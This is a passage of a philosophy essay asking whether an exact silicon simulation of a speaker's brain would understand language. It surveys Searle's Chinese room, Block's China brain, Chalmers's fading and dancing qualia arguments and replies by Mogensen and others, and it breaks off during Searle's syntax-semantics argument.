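# Would an exact silicon simulation of a speaker's brain understand language?

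## The clone case and the terms it needs

The clone case is a thought experiment about a copy of a person. The copy's brain exists only as a computer simulation, and the question is whether the copy understands the language it speaks. Philosophers have argued over closely related cases since at least 1980, when John Searle described the Chinese room, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding any of them.

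The answers fall into four broad groups. Functionalists hold that the copy understands, because its inner states play the same causal roles as the original's. Searle and others who tie the mind to biology reply that running a program does not reproduce whatever in living brains causes understanding. Externalists argue that what a speaker's words refer to depends partly on the speaker's history and surroundings, and a newly made copy has very little history. Dualists, who think that experience is something beyond the physical facts, can accept that the simulation is exact and still leave open whether the copy experiences anything.

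Much of this disagreement is real, but some of it comes from people picturing different copies or meaning different things by "the same" and "understands".

### The case, step by step

Mao stands for any fluent speaker of a language. Suppose a scanner records the state of every neuron in his brain at some moment, along with how strongly each neuron acts on the others. A supercomputer starts from this record and calculates, instant by instant, what each neuron does next. The clone has a body like Mao's, whose nerves carry signals to and from the supercomputer.

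Now someone asks the clone a question. The sound reaches its ears, signals pass to the simulated neurons, the neurons fire in the same pattern as Mao's would have, and the clone gives the answer Mao would have given. It does this for every question, including questions nobody has ever asked Mao. Does it understand what it hears and says?

The clone speaks "as Mao would" if it says what Mao would say in the clone's situation, had he just been through what the clone has been through. The comparison is not with what Mao is actually saying at the time, because the two lead separate lives from the moment of copying and the clone will soon know things that Mao does not.

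*Machines of Meaning* (2024) presents a closely related case. It supposes a simulated digital replica of a person who knows both English and Chinese, causally equivalent to that person, and places the replica inside Searle's room. The man in the room follows rules to feed Chinese symbols into the simulation, which returns a reply. Because the man is only part of a larger system, his ignorance of Chinese doesn't show whether the rest of the system understands it. This follows only if one accepts that the simulated person is causally the same as the real one. The paper assumes this, and much of the dispute over the clone is about whether readers should accept it.

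Nobody can build such a clone today. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and according to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, researchers at Fudan University simulated that many in 2024 on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors. But matching the number of neurons is not enough to reproduce a brain, and no existing model contains all the components that the article describes as necessary for an emulation. Even for mice, whose brains have roughly 70 million neurons, scientists have modelled only regions, such as a column of the visual cortex with 50,000 neurons.

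In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) go further and deny that anyone could ever build such a simulation. They argue that machines are logic systems and can at best partially emulate something as complex as the human mind and body, as a weather forecast partially emulates the weather. They state this conclusion in the short paper and leave the proof to their 2022 book.

If Landgrebe and Smith are right, an exact simulation is not a natural possibility, meaning that the actual world does not allow one. It might still be a logical possibility, meaning that its description contains no contradiction, and for many purposes a thought experiment needs no more than that. In the clone case, we hold Mao's behaviour and the workings of his neurons fixed to see whether understanding comes with them, and we can ask this even if no one can ever build the machine. But we could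 not easily draw conclusions about a real computer from the imagined clone, because a partial emulation might not talk like Mao at all.

### Three ways to make the copy

Discussions of brain simulation tend to slide between three set-ups, and a person can consistently give a different answer for each.

In gradual replacement there is only ever one speaker. Surgeons swap Mao's neurons for chips one at a time. Each chip receives the signals its neuron received and sends the signals its neuron would have sent. A reader's comment under *AI prediction case study 3*, a forum post about Searle, describes a version in which a tiny alien probe hollows out one of Searle's brain cells and passes on the correct signals so as not to disturb his thinking. The probe then spreads through most of his cerebrum. The commenter says Searle noticed nothing and asks at what point he stopped being conscious. The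 set-up doesn't justify the claim that he noticed nothing, because matching signals guarantee only that he would never report a change, and whether he would notice one is already a question about his mind.

The artificial-brain clone is a new individual. Engineers leave Mao unchanged and build a second body with a network of artificial neurons in its skull. The network has one artificial neuron for each of Mao's neurons, and they are physically connected in the same way as his.

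The clone case proper also involves a new individual, but its neurons are software, with no physical artificial neurons. A connection between two neurons is a number in the supercomputer's memory, and the circuits that update that number may update a million others. The set-up also allows a variant without a body, in which the clone receives and returns text.

| Set-up | Body | Personal history | Physical wiring |
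|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual replacement | Mao's own | Mao's own, without a break | Same layout as Mao's brain, in new material |
| Artificial-brain clone | A copy of Mao's | None before the copying, though it has Mao's apparent memories | Same layout as Mao's brain, in new material |
| The clone case | A copy of Mao's, or none | None before the copying, though it has Mao's apparent memories | That of a general-purpose computer |

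The differences matter because each one gives someone a reason to change their answer. A philosopher might think that Mao's word "kettle" refers to kettles because he has spent his life among them. She can say that Mao continues to understand throughout gradual replacement, since his history is never interrupted, and still doubt that a new clone understands. A philosopher who cares about the brain's physical layout may say that the artificial-brain clone understands and the software clone doesn't, although the two behave alike and have equally short histories. An argument that succeeds for gradual replacement therefore needs extra premises to apply to the clone case, one to cover the break in history and another to cover the loss of the brain's physical layout.

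### How much sameness

"The clone is just like Mao" can mean at least four things. From weakest to strongest:

1. Same behaviour. The copy gives the same outputs as Mao for the same inputs, whatever happens inside it. This is behavioural equivalence.
2. Same coarse functional organisation. The copy also has states that play the parts of Mao's beliefs, memories and wishes, and these lead to one another and to action as his do. How each state works on the inside may be quite different.
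3. Same neuron-level organisation. For every neuron in Mao's brain the copy has one element, and these elements affect one another as his neurons do.
4. Same physics. The copy matches Mao particle for particle.

Given the same kind of body and the same inputs, a copy that meets a stronger standard also meets the weaker ones, but not necessarily vice versa. Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024), in *Do Zombies Understand?*, imagine a chatbot, Z, that does at least as well as people on every language test anyone could devise. Z's inner workings may or may not resemble a human brain. *Verbal parity*, a forum essay, is named after a similar standard, which a machine meets if it responds to any written input with written output as appropriate as a human's. Both standards are in one respect looser than the behavioural equivalence on the list, because a machine could meet them and sound nothing like Mao.

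The essay's author thinks that a system understands when it contains a model of the world, with parts that correspond to things and relate to one another as those things do. This criterion concerns inner organisation rather than behaviour, but the organisation it requires is fairly coarse. For example, Mao remembers that the kettle is in the kitchen and he wants tea, so he goes to the kitchen. A machine could share that much organisation with him by having a database entry in place of the memory and a numerical priority in place of the wish, even if nothing in it resembled a neuron.

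Functionalists define a mental state by its causes, its effects and its links to other states, rather than by what it is made of. These relations can be described in more or less detail, so a functionalist has to choose a level of detail. The term "functional duplicate", which means a system whose parts stand in the same causal relations as the parts of the original, is also incomplete unless that level is stated. In a forum exchange under the heading *So if we're rejecting the Turing Test*, one commenter insists that philosophers' zombies match humans in structure as well as in behaviour. The other answers that it depends on the level at which one puts the black box, the part whose insides one agrees to ignore.

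For the clone, the black box goes around the single neuron. The simulation reproduces what each neuron does to its neighbours, and it may ignore the chemistry inside, so long as ignoring it makes no difference to the firing. So the clone belongs at the third level, with the same neuron-level organisation as Mao. It falls short of the fourth because a supercomputer is physically nothing like a brain. (For that reason the clone is not a philosophical zombie, even if it turns out to feel nothing: a zombie is physically identical to a conscious human.)

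This placement assumes that software neurons really affect one another. A sceptic would say that the computer only holds a very detailed description of neurons affecting one another, and would move the clone down the list, perhaps as far as mere sameness of behaviour. This doubt does not apply to the artificial-brain clone or to Mao after gradual replacement, because their parts physically affect one another. Otherwise all three sit at the same level and differ in body, history and wiring.

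### Three things "understands" can mean

The clone is reading in the living room. Someone calls from the next room, "The kettle is boiling."

The clone gets up, turns off the gas and asks who wants tea. If a visitor asks whether there is hot water, the clone says yes. If the visitor asks whether the kettle is empty, the clone says it shouldn't be. In one sense of the word, responding in these ways is understanding the sentence. Goldstein and Stanovsky define functional understanding as performing a task at least as well as a human expert. *A Loosely Wittgensteinian Conception of the Linguistic Understanding of Artificial Neural Networks* comes close to equating understanding with competence. On its account, a being understands a language if it can handle a wide variety of linguistic tasks and adapt to new ones by itself, which rules out reciting by rote. Nothing more is required. By this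 standard the clone understands the sentence if Mao does, because the case stipulates that the two perform alike.

A second sense concerns meaning. When Mao hears the sentence, he comes to think that the kettle is boiling, and his thought is about the kettle. Philosophers call this property of being about something intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives as examples wanting some chocolate and thinking about Manhattan, or about Harry Potter, who does not exist. Landgrebe and Smith would deny that any state of the clone is about the kettle, because they hold that a machine's internal processes have no meaning of their own and that any meaning people find in them depends on the observer. An externalist may hesitate to attribute such a state to the clone because it has so far touched only one kettle, while Mao has filled and emptied many.

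Suppose the kettle is cold, but a radiator's hiss leads the clone to say that the kettle is boiling. The clone has made a mistake about the kettle only if it has states with meaning. Otherwise, it has merely produced a sentence that its listeners take to be false, though its behaviour is the same in both cases.

Understanding a sentence can also involve subjective experience. Someone who hears "the kettle is boiling" in a language they know, and then hears the same news in a language they do not, will usually report a difference beyond what they can do with the information, because the meaning seems to arrive together with the sound only in the first case. Subjective experience in general is called phenomenal consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, and the felt qualities of such states are called qualia. Goldstein and Stanovsky use "conscious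 understanding" to mean functional understanding accompanied by this kind of experience. In this sense, the clone understands the sentence only if there is something it is like for the clone to hear it.

Their two definitions leave out meaning, which matters here because a system might have either meaning or experience without the other. One could hold that the clone's states are about kettles, because its eyes and ears keep those states matched to real kettles, but that it feels nothing. One could also hold that the clone has every experience Mao would have on hearing the sentence, but that on its first morning its thoughts are not yet about any actual kettle. The second combination sounds odd, but it contains no obvious contradiction.

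In a 2010 passage quoted by Goldstein and Stanovsky, Searle names consciousness and intentionality separately and presents the Chinese room as proof that running a program is not enough for either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that the original 1980 argument, whose conclusion was about understanding, does not directly support this restatement. Anyone who denies on Searle's authority that the clone understands therefore has to specify what it lacks. A longer history with objects such as kettles might be relevant if the clone lacks intentionality, but it is hard to see why that would help if it lacks consciousness.

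## The functionalist case that the clone understands

Functionalists have a short argument that the clone understands what it hears:

1. Causal organisation fixes understanding. If the parts of two systems affect one another in the same way, at the level of detail that settles how the systems behave, then the two understand the same things.
2. The clone has Mao's causal organisation at that level.
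3. Mao understands his language.
4. Therefore the clone understands it too.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and premise 3 is part of the thought experiment's setup. Premise 2 assumes that simulated neurons really act on one another, which some philosophers deny. Assuming for now that they do, whether the argument succeeds depends on premise 1.

One could make premise 1 true by defining understanding a sentence as being in a state with certain causes and effects. Anything in such a state would then understand the sentence. But a critic of functionalism will reject the definition, so this won't persuade her. The philosopher David Chalmers looked for an argument that she could not dismiss so easily. His argument is about experience, so a functionalist who wants to use it for the clone still has to show that it also applies to understanding.

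### The same organisation, the same experience

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defends the principle of organisational invariance. Under this principle, if a system has conscious experiences, any system with the same functional organisation, at a fine enough grain, has experiences of exactly the same quality.

To specify a functional organisation, one lists a number of components, a set of possible states for each, and the rules by which the states depend on one another. Write s₁(t), …, sₙ(t) for the states of n components at time t, and x(t) for the input from outside. The organisation is then a set of rules of the form

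sᵢ(t+1) = fᵢ(s₁(t), …, sₙ(t), x(t)),

one for each component, plus a rule that links the states to the system's output. Nothing in the rules depends on what the components are made of. Two systems share an organisation if we can pair off their components so that each pair follows the same rule.

Chalmers adds that the organisation must be described in enough detail to determine what the system is disposed to do, and he thinks the level of neurons is probably enough. The two systems must also be in corresponding states at the time in question, since otherwise a man's sleeping twin would count as sharing his organisation. So the principle, too, compares the clone with Mao as he would be in the clone's situation.

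The principle is a claim about natural possibility, but Chalmers accepts that a duplicate without experience may be logically possible. Even a dualist can agree with the principle, provided she thinks the laws of nature tie experience only to how matter is organised.

### The China brain

The obvious way to attack such a principle is to describe something that has the right organisation but plainly has no experience. In 1978 Ned Block proposed the population of China. Every citizen has a list of phone numbers, and whenever their phone rings, they call everyone on the list. Nobody has to speak, because only the pattern of calls matters. The lists make it match the pattern of neurons firing in someone who is, for example, in pain. (China has about 1.4 billion people, so each would have to do the work of about sixty neurons.) Could China as a whole be in pain while nobody in China felt any?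 Block was mainly interested in qualia, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that his scenario applies just as well to understanding a language.

If the China brain has no experience, despite having the same functional organisation as a conscious brain, it is a case of what philosophers call absent qualia.

The idea is older than Block's paper. In "The Game", a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, who wrote as A. Dneprov, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to one another for four hours. The next day they learn that together they had translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The hero concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking isn't thinking. The stadium is a weaker objection to functionalism than the China brain, because the students are organized as a digital computer rather than like the neurons of someone who knows Portuguese.

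Daniel Dennett replies to Block that the China brain would have a mind. He thinks people deny this because they picture a crowd with telephones and don't seriously try to imagine billions of coordinated exchanges adding up to a person's thoughts.

Sydney Shoemaker answers that absent qualia are impossible because people can know from the inside that they are in pain. If a state with no feeling could do everything pain does, including causing the belief that one is in pain, that belief would arise whether or not anything hurt, and nobody could have this knowledge. A defender of Block can reply that Mao's belief counts as knowledge because real pain caused it, even if something else could have caused the same belief in another creature. Philosophers disagree about whether that is enough for knowledge.

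David Cole applied the intuition against machine understanding to his own brain. He imagined that each of his neurons was conscious and knew exactly what it was doing. He argued that the neurons would find it incredible that their activity produced somebody who understood English, because none of them understood a word, but they would be wrong. Chalmers makes a similar point without conscious neurons. He says it is just as hard to believe that a hundred billion brain cells could produce experience, yet they do.

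All of this weakens the intuition that the China brain feels nothing, but it doesn't show that it feels anything. Chalmers calls this a stand-off and thinks it can be resolved by asking what would happen at the stages between a brain and its duplicate.

### Replacing the neurons one by one

That question goes back at least to the replies published with Searle's Chinese room article. Searle claimed that understanding depends on particular causal powers of the brain. In *The 'causal power' of machines*, Pylyshyn (1980) responded by imagining that chips gradually replace your brain cells. If Searle is right, Pylyshyn wrote, you would in all likelihood go on speaking exactly as you do now, but you would eventually stop meaning anything by it. What other people took for your words would be, for you, just noises that the circuits made you produce.

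Pylyshyn found this astonishing and thought its oddness counted against Searle. He also challenged Searle to name the level at which the right material matters, whether cells, protein molecules or atoms, because at any level one could build a perfect simulation out of the wrong material. But a determined opponent can accept the odd result. To press her further, one has to describe what the patient experiences as the words lose their meaning.

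Chalmers lists Savitt, Cuda and Searle among those who discussed similar scenarios before him. He added a close examination of the intermediate stages of the process, and he asked about experience, whereas Pylyshyn had asked about meaning.

### Fading qualia

Assume, in order to refute it, that a silicon system with Mao's organisation would have no experience at all. Chalmers calls such a system Robot. Between Mao and Robot we can describe a long series of intermediate systems. In the first, a single chip does the job of a single neuron. Tiny transducers turn the electrical and chemical signals that reach the chip into digital ones, the chip computes the response, and other devices turn the response back into the signals that the neuron would have sent. In the next system, chips replace two neighbouring neurons, and an ordinary digital link connects the chips to each other. As the silicon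 region grows, the biochemistry survives only around its edges, and in Robot there is none left. (If the brain's glial cells also play a part in its organisation, chips replace those too.)

Replacing a brain's neurons one at a time takes about 86 billion steps. The argument requires only that each system in the series is possible, not that anyone could carry out the replacements. In Chalmers's example, each system watches the same basketball game, with a roaring crowd and players in bright red and yellow, and behaves exactly as Mao would. Mao's experience is vivid, and Robot by assumption has none. The question is what the systems between them experience.

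No scale for the vividness of experience exists, but suppose one did, with Mao's experience at 100 and Robot's at 0. Unless some single replacement changes the score by more than one point, at least one system in the series must score between 49 and 51, roughly half of Mao's vividness. If the loss were spread evenly, each neuron would account for about a billionth of a point.

The half-replaced system has 43 billion neurons and 43 billion chips, and its experience may have partly faded. If its experience is still as vivid as Mao's, the loss happens later in the series, and if it has none, the loss happened earlier. So somewhere in the series, either replacing one neuron made a large difference or there is a system with faded experience.

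If one neuron made all the difference, surgeons could switch the whole experience of a basketball game on and off by swapping that neuron with its chip and back. Chalmers argues that this would require a sudden break in the laws of nature of a kind we find nowhere else, and that any particular breaking point would be arbitrary, though he does not claim to disprove the possibility. We could also replace the crucial neuron itself step by step, in which case replacing a few molecules would extinguish the experience.

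So suppose instead that experience fades. Chalmers calls the faded system Joe. Where Mao sees bright red, Joe sees a tepid pink. Many shades that Mao can tell apart in experience look the same to Joe, the roar of the crowd is a distant rumble, and Mao's throbbing headache is only a twinge. But Joe has Mao's organisation, so he admires the brilliant red of the uniforms and complains about the noise. He isn't lying. If a judgement is a functional state, he judges that his experience is vivid, and no amount of reflection will correct him. (Searle describes a patient who does notice the change but has lost control of what he says. Chalmers replies that nothing in a system organised like Mao could hold the extra belief.)

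Chalmers thinks that a being like Joe is very implausible, because Joe is conscious and reasons as well as Mao does, yet is wrong about nearly everything he experiences. When experience fades in ordinary ways, as when someone falls asleep, functioning changes too. A drowsy person doesn't go on discriminating colours perfectly and announcing how bright they are. Some patients with brain damage deny that they are blind, but unlike Joe, they have damaged mechanisms for forming beliefs. Chalmers concludes that the most reasonable hypothesis is that nothing fades, in which case Robot's experiences are just as rich as Mao's, contrary to the assumption.

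Chalmers's reasoning resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing grains of sand one at a time seems to prove that a single grain is still a heap. The paradox depends on ignoring borderline cases, whereas Chalmers allows for them and argues, on separate grounds, that the particular kind he describes is not credible.

Tiny people, instead of silicon chips, could replace the neurons one at a time, which would produce something like the China brain. Some of them could then take over the others' jobs and keep written records, until one person was doing everything with marks on paper. Chalmers sees no more reason for experience to fade in this series than on the way to Robot, as long as each step preserves the organisation. Anyone who accepts the argument for chips but rejects it for people therefore has to explain why.

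A critic could also deny that a chip can do a neuron's job, perhaps because no computer can calculate what a neuron does. If so, the clone could not exist, because it depends on a computer calculating exactly that. The principle could still be true, since it applies only to systems that share an organisation.

### Losing experience without fading

Is a sudden loss really so strange? Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, discusses a proposal by Sebastián and Martínez, in which the vividness of experience, H, changes over time according to

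dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵,

where L depends on the number of active neurons. To find the levels at which vividness can settle, set the right-hand side to zero. One solution is H = 0. The others satisfy H² = (1 ± √(1 + 4L))/2, and the one with the plus sign is stable as long as L is greater than −1/4. As L falls towards −1/4, this stable level sinks to about 0.71. If L falls any further, the level disappears and H heads for zero. The loss of one more neuron could thus put an end to a fairly vivid experience.

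Mogensen is not convinced. Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think that vividness obeys such an equation. H also still passes through every value between 0.71 and zero as it falls, so we would again have somebody like Joe, however briefly.

Mogensen's own response relies on vagueness. Suppose that an experience is a certain large-scale pattern of brain activity, as a biological theory of consciousness might hold. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity, because there is no exact proportion of neurons that a brain must have. Mogensen compares this to gradually replacing the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold. At some point there is no fact about whether the statue is a bronze of Aristotle, but it never becomes a bronze of anyone else.

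In the same way, he suggests, it becomes indeterminate whether the half-replaced system has Mao's vivid experience, and it is never true that the system has a duller one. So there is no conscious subject who mistakes pink for bright red. We also cannot truly say of any particular neuron that replacing it ended the experience.

Some philosophers think vague words have exact boundaries that we cannot find. They would have to accept that one neuron makes the difference, and Mogensen offers them an analogy. If someone writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" over and over in an ever fainter hand, the writing fades, but the socks it describes remain bright yellow until there is no sentence left to read. If experience is like this, the brain state that carries it could degrade by tiny steps while the game looked just as bright, until the experience disappeared.

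The appeal to vagueness requires that there can sometimes be no definite answer to whether a being is conscious, which many philosophers, Chalmers included, find hard to accept. Mogensen replies that life became conscious through a very long series of small evolutionary changes, and that a sharp boundary somewhere in that series would be incredible. He also needs a holistic view of the brain, on which the parts of a conscious pattern are conscious only because of the whole they belong to. Suppose the surgeons first replace all the neurons that handle vision. If the remaining neurons could produce hearing and smell by themselves, the patient would definitely have no visual experience while insisting that he could see the game, and Chalmers's problem would return. Holism is controversial, but Chalmers accepts a version of it with some caveats, so he is not well placed to object.

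If Mogensen is right, someone who already believes that experience requires neurons can keep believing it without accepting that a case like Joe's is possible. Mogensen doesn't argue that Robot lacks experience, but this is still a serious loss for the functionalist, whose argument was meant to persuade such people.

### Dancing qualia

Even if the fading argument works, it shows only that a silicon duplicate has some kind of experience. The duplicate might have a blue experience where Mao has a red one, and have always called it "red", a possibility philosophers call inverted qualia. The systems between Mao and such a duplicate would pose no special problem, since each could still be right about which colours differ and how intense they are.

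To rule out inversion, Chalmers divides the series into ten equal stretches of about 8.6 billion neurons each. He argues that red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable changes to lead from one to the other, so at least one stretch must make a difference that a single person would notice if he had both experiences. For simplicity, let the systems at the two ends of that stretch be Mao, who sees the apple on his desk as red, and Bill, who has chips in place of a tenth of Mao's neurons and sees the apple as blue.

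Now surgeons put a copy of Bill's silicon circuit into Mao's head as a backup and connect it to a switch. Mao's neural circuit and the silicon one both receive the incoming signals, which keeps them in sync, but only one at a time sends signals to the rest of his brain. When the neural circuit is in control, Mao sees a red apple. When someone flips the switch, Mao becomes physically just like Bill, apart from some idle tissue, and so by assumption he sees a blue apple. If someone keeps flipping the switch, the apple he sees should alternate between red and blue.

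But the rest of Mao's brain gets the same signals either way, so he doesn't flinch, lose his train of thought or say that something odd is happening. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than Joe's case, because the change is large and sudden and Mao may be giving the apple his full attention. The same set-up also counts against absent qualia if the experience switches between vivid and faded.

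Chalmers adds that someone could in principle perform the experiment, but that there would be no point, because we know the subject will report a steady red. He thinks such a report would be hard to dispute seriously. But someone who believes in dancing qualia predicts the same report, so the experiment could not distinguish the two views. The argument has to rest on how implausible it is that Mao would fail to notice the change.

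Chalmers admits that the argument can't exclude a slight inversion, such as one between neighbouring shades of red, or an inversion at the edge of vision where Mao isn't paying attention. He also admits that the replaced circuit must be fairly small, because a switch that controlled half the brain might create a new person, who would have no reason to notice a change.

The argument has two more gaps that concern the clone. We can only switch between circuits that run at the same speed, so the argument doesn't rule out that a much slower simulation has different experiences. Mao also has the same past whichever way the switch is set, so the argument doesn't rule out that experience depends on personal history, which the clone lacks. Chalmers thinks both ideas are far-fetched. He adds that one can test a slowed-down or sped-up version of the copy, and that the systems in the fading series,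 unlike the two circuits, could differ in their history.

### A change in experience or an experience of change

*Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument* (van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima, 1998) makes a different objection, that Chalmers counts two subjects as one. It calls the man with the switch Bob, the whole system CarboBob when his natural visual cortex is connected, and SiliBob when the silicon cortex is connected. CarboBob sees red and SiliBob sees blue, so the experience changes when the switch flips. But it does not follow that anyone experiences a change, just as it does not follow when one person looks away from an apple and another looks at it.

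Chalmers writes that "my" experience changes before "my" eyes. van Heuveln and colleagues object that this wording assumes a single observer who receives red from one cortex and blue from the other, as if someone sat in the rest of the brain watching a screen. In their view, we could equally count two subjects who take turns. They don't insist on two, because they think nobody has a neutral way to decide. Instead, they ask whether the newly connected system experiences any change, and give reasons for thinking it does not.

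One reason SiliBob would not notice the apple changing colour has to do with his memory. To notice, he has to compare how the apple looks now with how he remembers it. If, as has been proposed, people recall a visual experience by reactivating some of the same mechanisms that produced it, then SiliBob's recall also relies on silicon. He therefore both sees the apple as blue and remembers it as blue.

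Another reason comes from a more drastic switch, in which each flip destroys Bob's whole brain and instantly creates a duplicate made of the other material. The new brain would be the same whether or not an earlier one had existed, so it's hard to see how its owner could detect that his predecessor saw another colour.

Chalmers has a partial answer to the whole-brain version, since he has already said that replacing half a brain might create a new person. That answer is much less natural for a small piece of visual cortex. The memory argument, however, works for a piece of any size, and it explains, without making Mao irrational, why he would notice nothing. He would be right about his present experience and wrong only in thinking it had been the same all along, a far milder error than the one Chalmers's argument requires.

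Joe's error is harder to explain in this way because he is wrong about his present experience and claims to see differences between shades that all look alike to him. The objection is therefore weaker against the fading argument than against the dancing one. In 1995 Chalmers considered the dancing argument stronger, even against absent qualia, but Mogensen reports that Chalmers has since reversed the ranking.

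### Whether a large change could go unnoticed

Both arguments rely on the idea that a rational, attentive person can tell roughly what his experience is like. Schwitzgebel's blog post *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge* (2010) denies that we can rely on this idea here. He sees nothing absurd in introspection missing a real difference in experience if the front of the brain receives exactly the same input from the back before and after the switch. A commenter on the post defended Chalmers by pointing out that he never claimed to have found a contradiction, since he grants that fading and dancing qualia are logically possible.

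That defence is accurate, but it doesn't settle how implausible an unnoticed change would be. Our confidence in introspection comes from people whose brains consist entirely of neurons. In such people, large changes in experience normally go together with changes in what the brain does, which give them something to notice. The replacement cases are designed to separate the two, so ordinary experience is a poor guide to them. The critic also already believes that Robot, being silicon, is wrong when it says that it is conscious, so she will want to know why Joe, who is half silicon, deserves more trust.

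Chalmers answers that Joe is conscious and Robot is not, so Robot's false reports are not really anyone's mistake. He also insists that Joe has no malfunction, because Joe's organisation is the same as Mao's. According to Mogensen, Block objects that this begs the question, since whatever Joe uses to observe his own experience is clearly misfiring, and one may call that a malfunction whether or not it shows up in his organisation. Block is also sympathetic to theories on which activity in the visual areas is enough for visual experience, even when the rest of the brain has no access to it. If one of these theories is correct, a person with a perfectly healthy brain can have experiences that their judgements do not reflect.

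Chalmers also replies that the molecules in everyone's brain constantly change without altering its organisation. If experience depended on such details, and large changes in it could go unnoticed, our own qualia might be changing right now. We reject this only because we assume that we would notice. This is a good reply to someone who thinks that any physical detail might matter. It has less force against a critic who thinks that only the difference between living neurons and silicon matters, since these molecular changes never turn neurons into silicon. That critic still has to explain why this difference matters when the others do not, which is close to what Pylyshyn demanded of Searle.

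### From experience to understanding

Suppose that the fading argument succeeds. Does it show that the clone understands "The kettle is boiling"?

The clone has functional understanding by stipulation. The argument applies directly to conscious understanding, because a duplicate with all of Mao's experiences will have the experience of grasping the sentence.

Chalmers's argument about experience is harder to adapt to meaning. Pylyshyn's patient stops meaning anything by his words, and he need not feel any different as it happens. To adapt the argument, we would have to say it is absurd that a patient in the middle of the series only half means what he says while sincerely claiming to mean all of it. But people often misjudge their own understanding. A student nods through a lecture on inflation and finds out in the exam that she had not followed it. A man uses "refute" for years when he means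 "deny". These mistakes are very different from being wrong about whether one has a splitting headache. So the premise Chalmers relies on, that rational people are not massively mistaken about their experience, looks much weaker when we apply it to understanding.

The functionalist can answer that these everyday mistakes show up in behavior. The student fails the exam, and the man gets puzzled looks from lawyers. With enough questioning, we'll find something they can't do. The half-replaced patient, however, passes every test that Mao passes. He can explain what a kettle is, fetch one, correct other people's errors about kettles and admit which facts about them he doesn't know. So the student and the man are no precedent for him, just as a drowsy spectator is no precedent for Joe.

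This answer removes the precedent, but it doesn't make an unnoticed loss of meaning absurd again. Joe's case was troubling because we expect people to have some direct awareness of their own pains and colour experiences, whatever the tests show. We have less reason to expect this for meaning. On an externalist view, introspection can't reveal everything that determines what "kettle" refers to. If a patient's word could lose its reference without any change in his experience, he would have no reason to notice the loss.

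Suppose someone flips the switch while Mao is saying "The kettle is boiling", so that "kettle" has a meaning when he starts saying it and none when he finishes. If the flip also removes the feeling of grasping the word, Mao fails to notice a change in his own experience, and Chalmers can object as before. But if every feeling stays in place, it is far from clear what Mao has failed to notice. The argument from experience to understanding is therefore only as strong as the link between meaning something and being aware of it.

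The vagueness reply is also easier to accept for understanding than for consciousness. Many philosophers doubt that consciousness could have borderline cases, but understanding has familiar ones, such as a child who is still learning what "yesterday" means. The child's difficulties show in her behaviour, as the patient's would not. Even so, someone who thinks that meaning depends on neurons doesn't have to find a particular neuron at which it disappeared.

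The functionalist needs more than fading and dancing qualia to explain meaning, and Pylyshyn offers a start. He concedes that functionalism is incomplete unless it explains why a system's states mean one thing and not another. We can read the same states of an isolated computer as numbers, letters or a description of a scene. But if we connected the machine to sense organs, let it interact freely with people and objects, and enabled it to draw inferences, we could no longer assign meanings to its states as we liked and still make sense of its behaviour. If a clone hears a whistle, says that the kettle is boiling and walks over to turn off the gas, we can hardly maintain that its thought is about chess. Pylyshyn expects that some people will still insist that they know what their own thoughts are about in a way that no account of a machine's connections could capture, and he suspects that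 disagreements resting on such intuitions may never be resolved.

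## Searle's case that a simulated brain does not understand

Pylyshyn described his patient in reply to Searle's argument that no computer can understand anything merely by running a program. Searle (1980) made this argument in *Minds, brains, and programs* against what he calls strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands and that its program explains how people understand. He doesn't object to weak AI, which treats computer models only as useful tools for studying the mind. The clone's brain is a program, so if Searle is right, running that program can't be enough to make the clone understand.

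### The man in the room

At the time, Roger Schank's group at Yale had programs that answered questions about short stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Readers aren't told whether he ate the hamburger, but they assume he didn't. Schank's program could give the same answer because it stored information about what usually happens in restaurants.

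Searle imagines doing the program's work by hand. Someone locks him in a room with a batch of Chinese writing, which he can't read. A second batch comes with rules, in English, for matching its symbols to those in the first. A third comes with more rules, for choosing which symbols to hand back. He can tell the symbols apart only by their shapes. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and his replies answers, but he doesn't know this. Eventually he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that his answers are as good as a native speaker's.

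The people outside also give Searle stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. His answers in both languages look equally good to them, but he understands only the English stories. He concludes that a computer running the program doesn't understand the Chinese stories either, since it has nothing that he lacks.

Critics told Searle that understanding comes in degrees. He agrees, and says he understands stories in English, less well in French, even less in German, and not at all in Chinese. But he thinks the computer's understanding is zero, like his car's. So he can't accept that the clone understands its language even a little.

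### Syntax and semantics

Scientific American (1990) printed a later version of the argument, in which Searle promises "a simple and decisive refutation" of strong AI, together with a reply by the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland. Churchland and Churchland, in *Could a Machine Think?*, list his axioms, which amount to this:

1. Programs are purely syntactic. They consist of rules for handling symbols according to their shapes.
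2. Minds have semantic contents. A thought is about something.
3. Syntax is not sufficient for semantics.
4. Therefore programs are not sufficient for minds.

A rule might tell the man to write one string of marks whenever he sees another. He can follow it perfectly without knowing that one of the marks means "kettle". The belief that the kettle is boiling, by contrast, is the belief it is because of its content. It has no particular shape, since people can express it in many languages. The Chinese room is meant to support the third premise by describing a man who has all the syntax he needs but no semantics for the Chinese.

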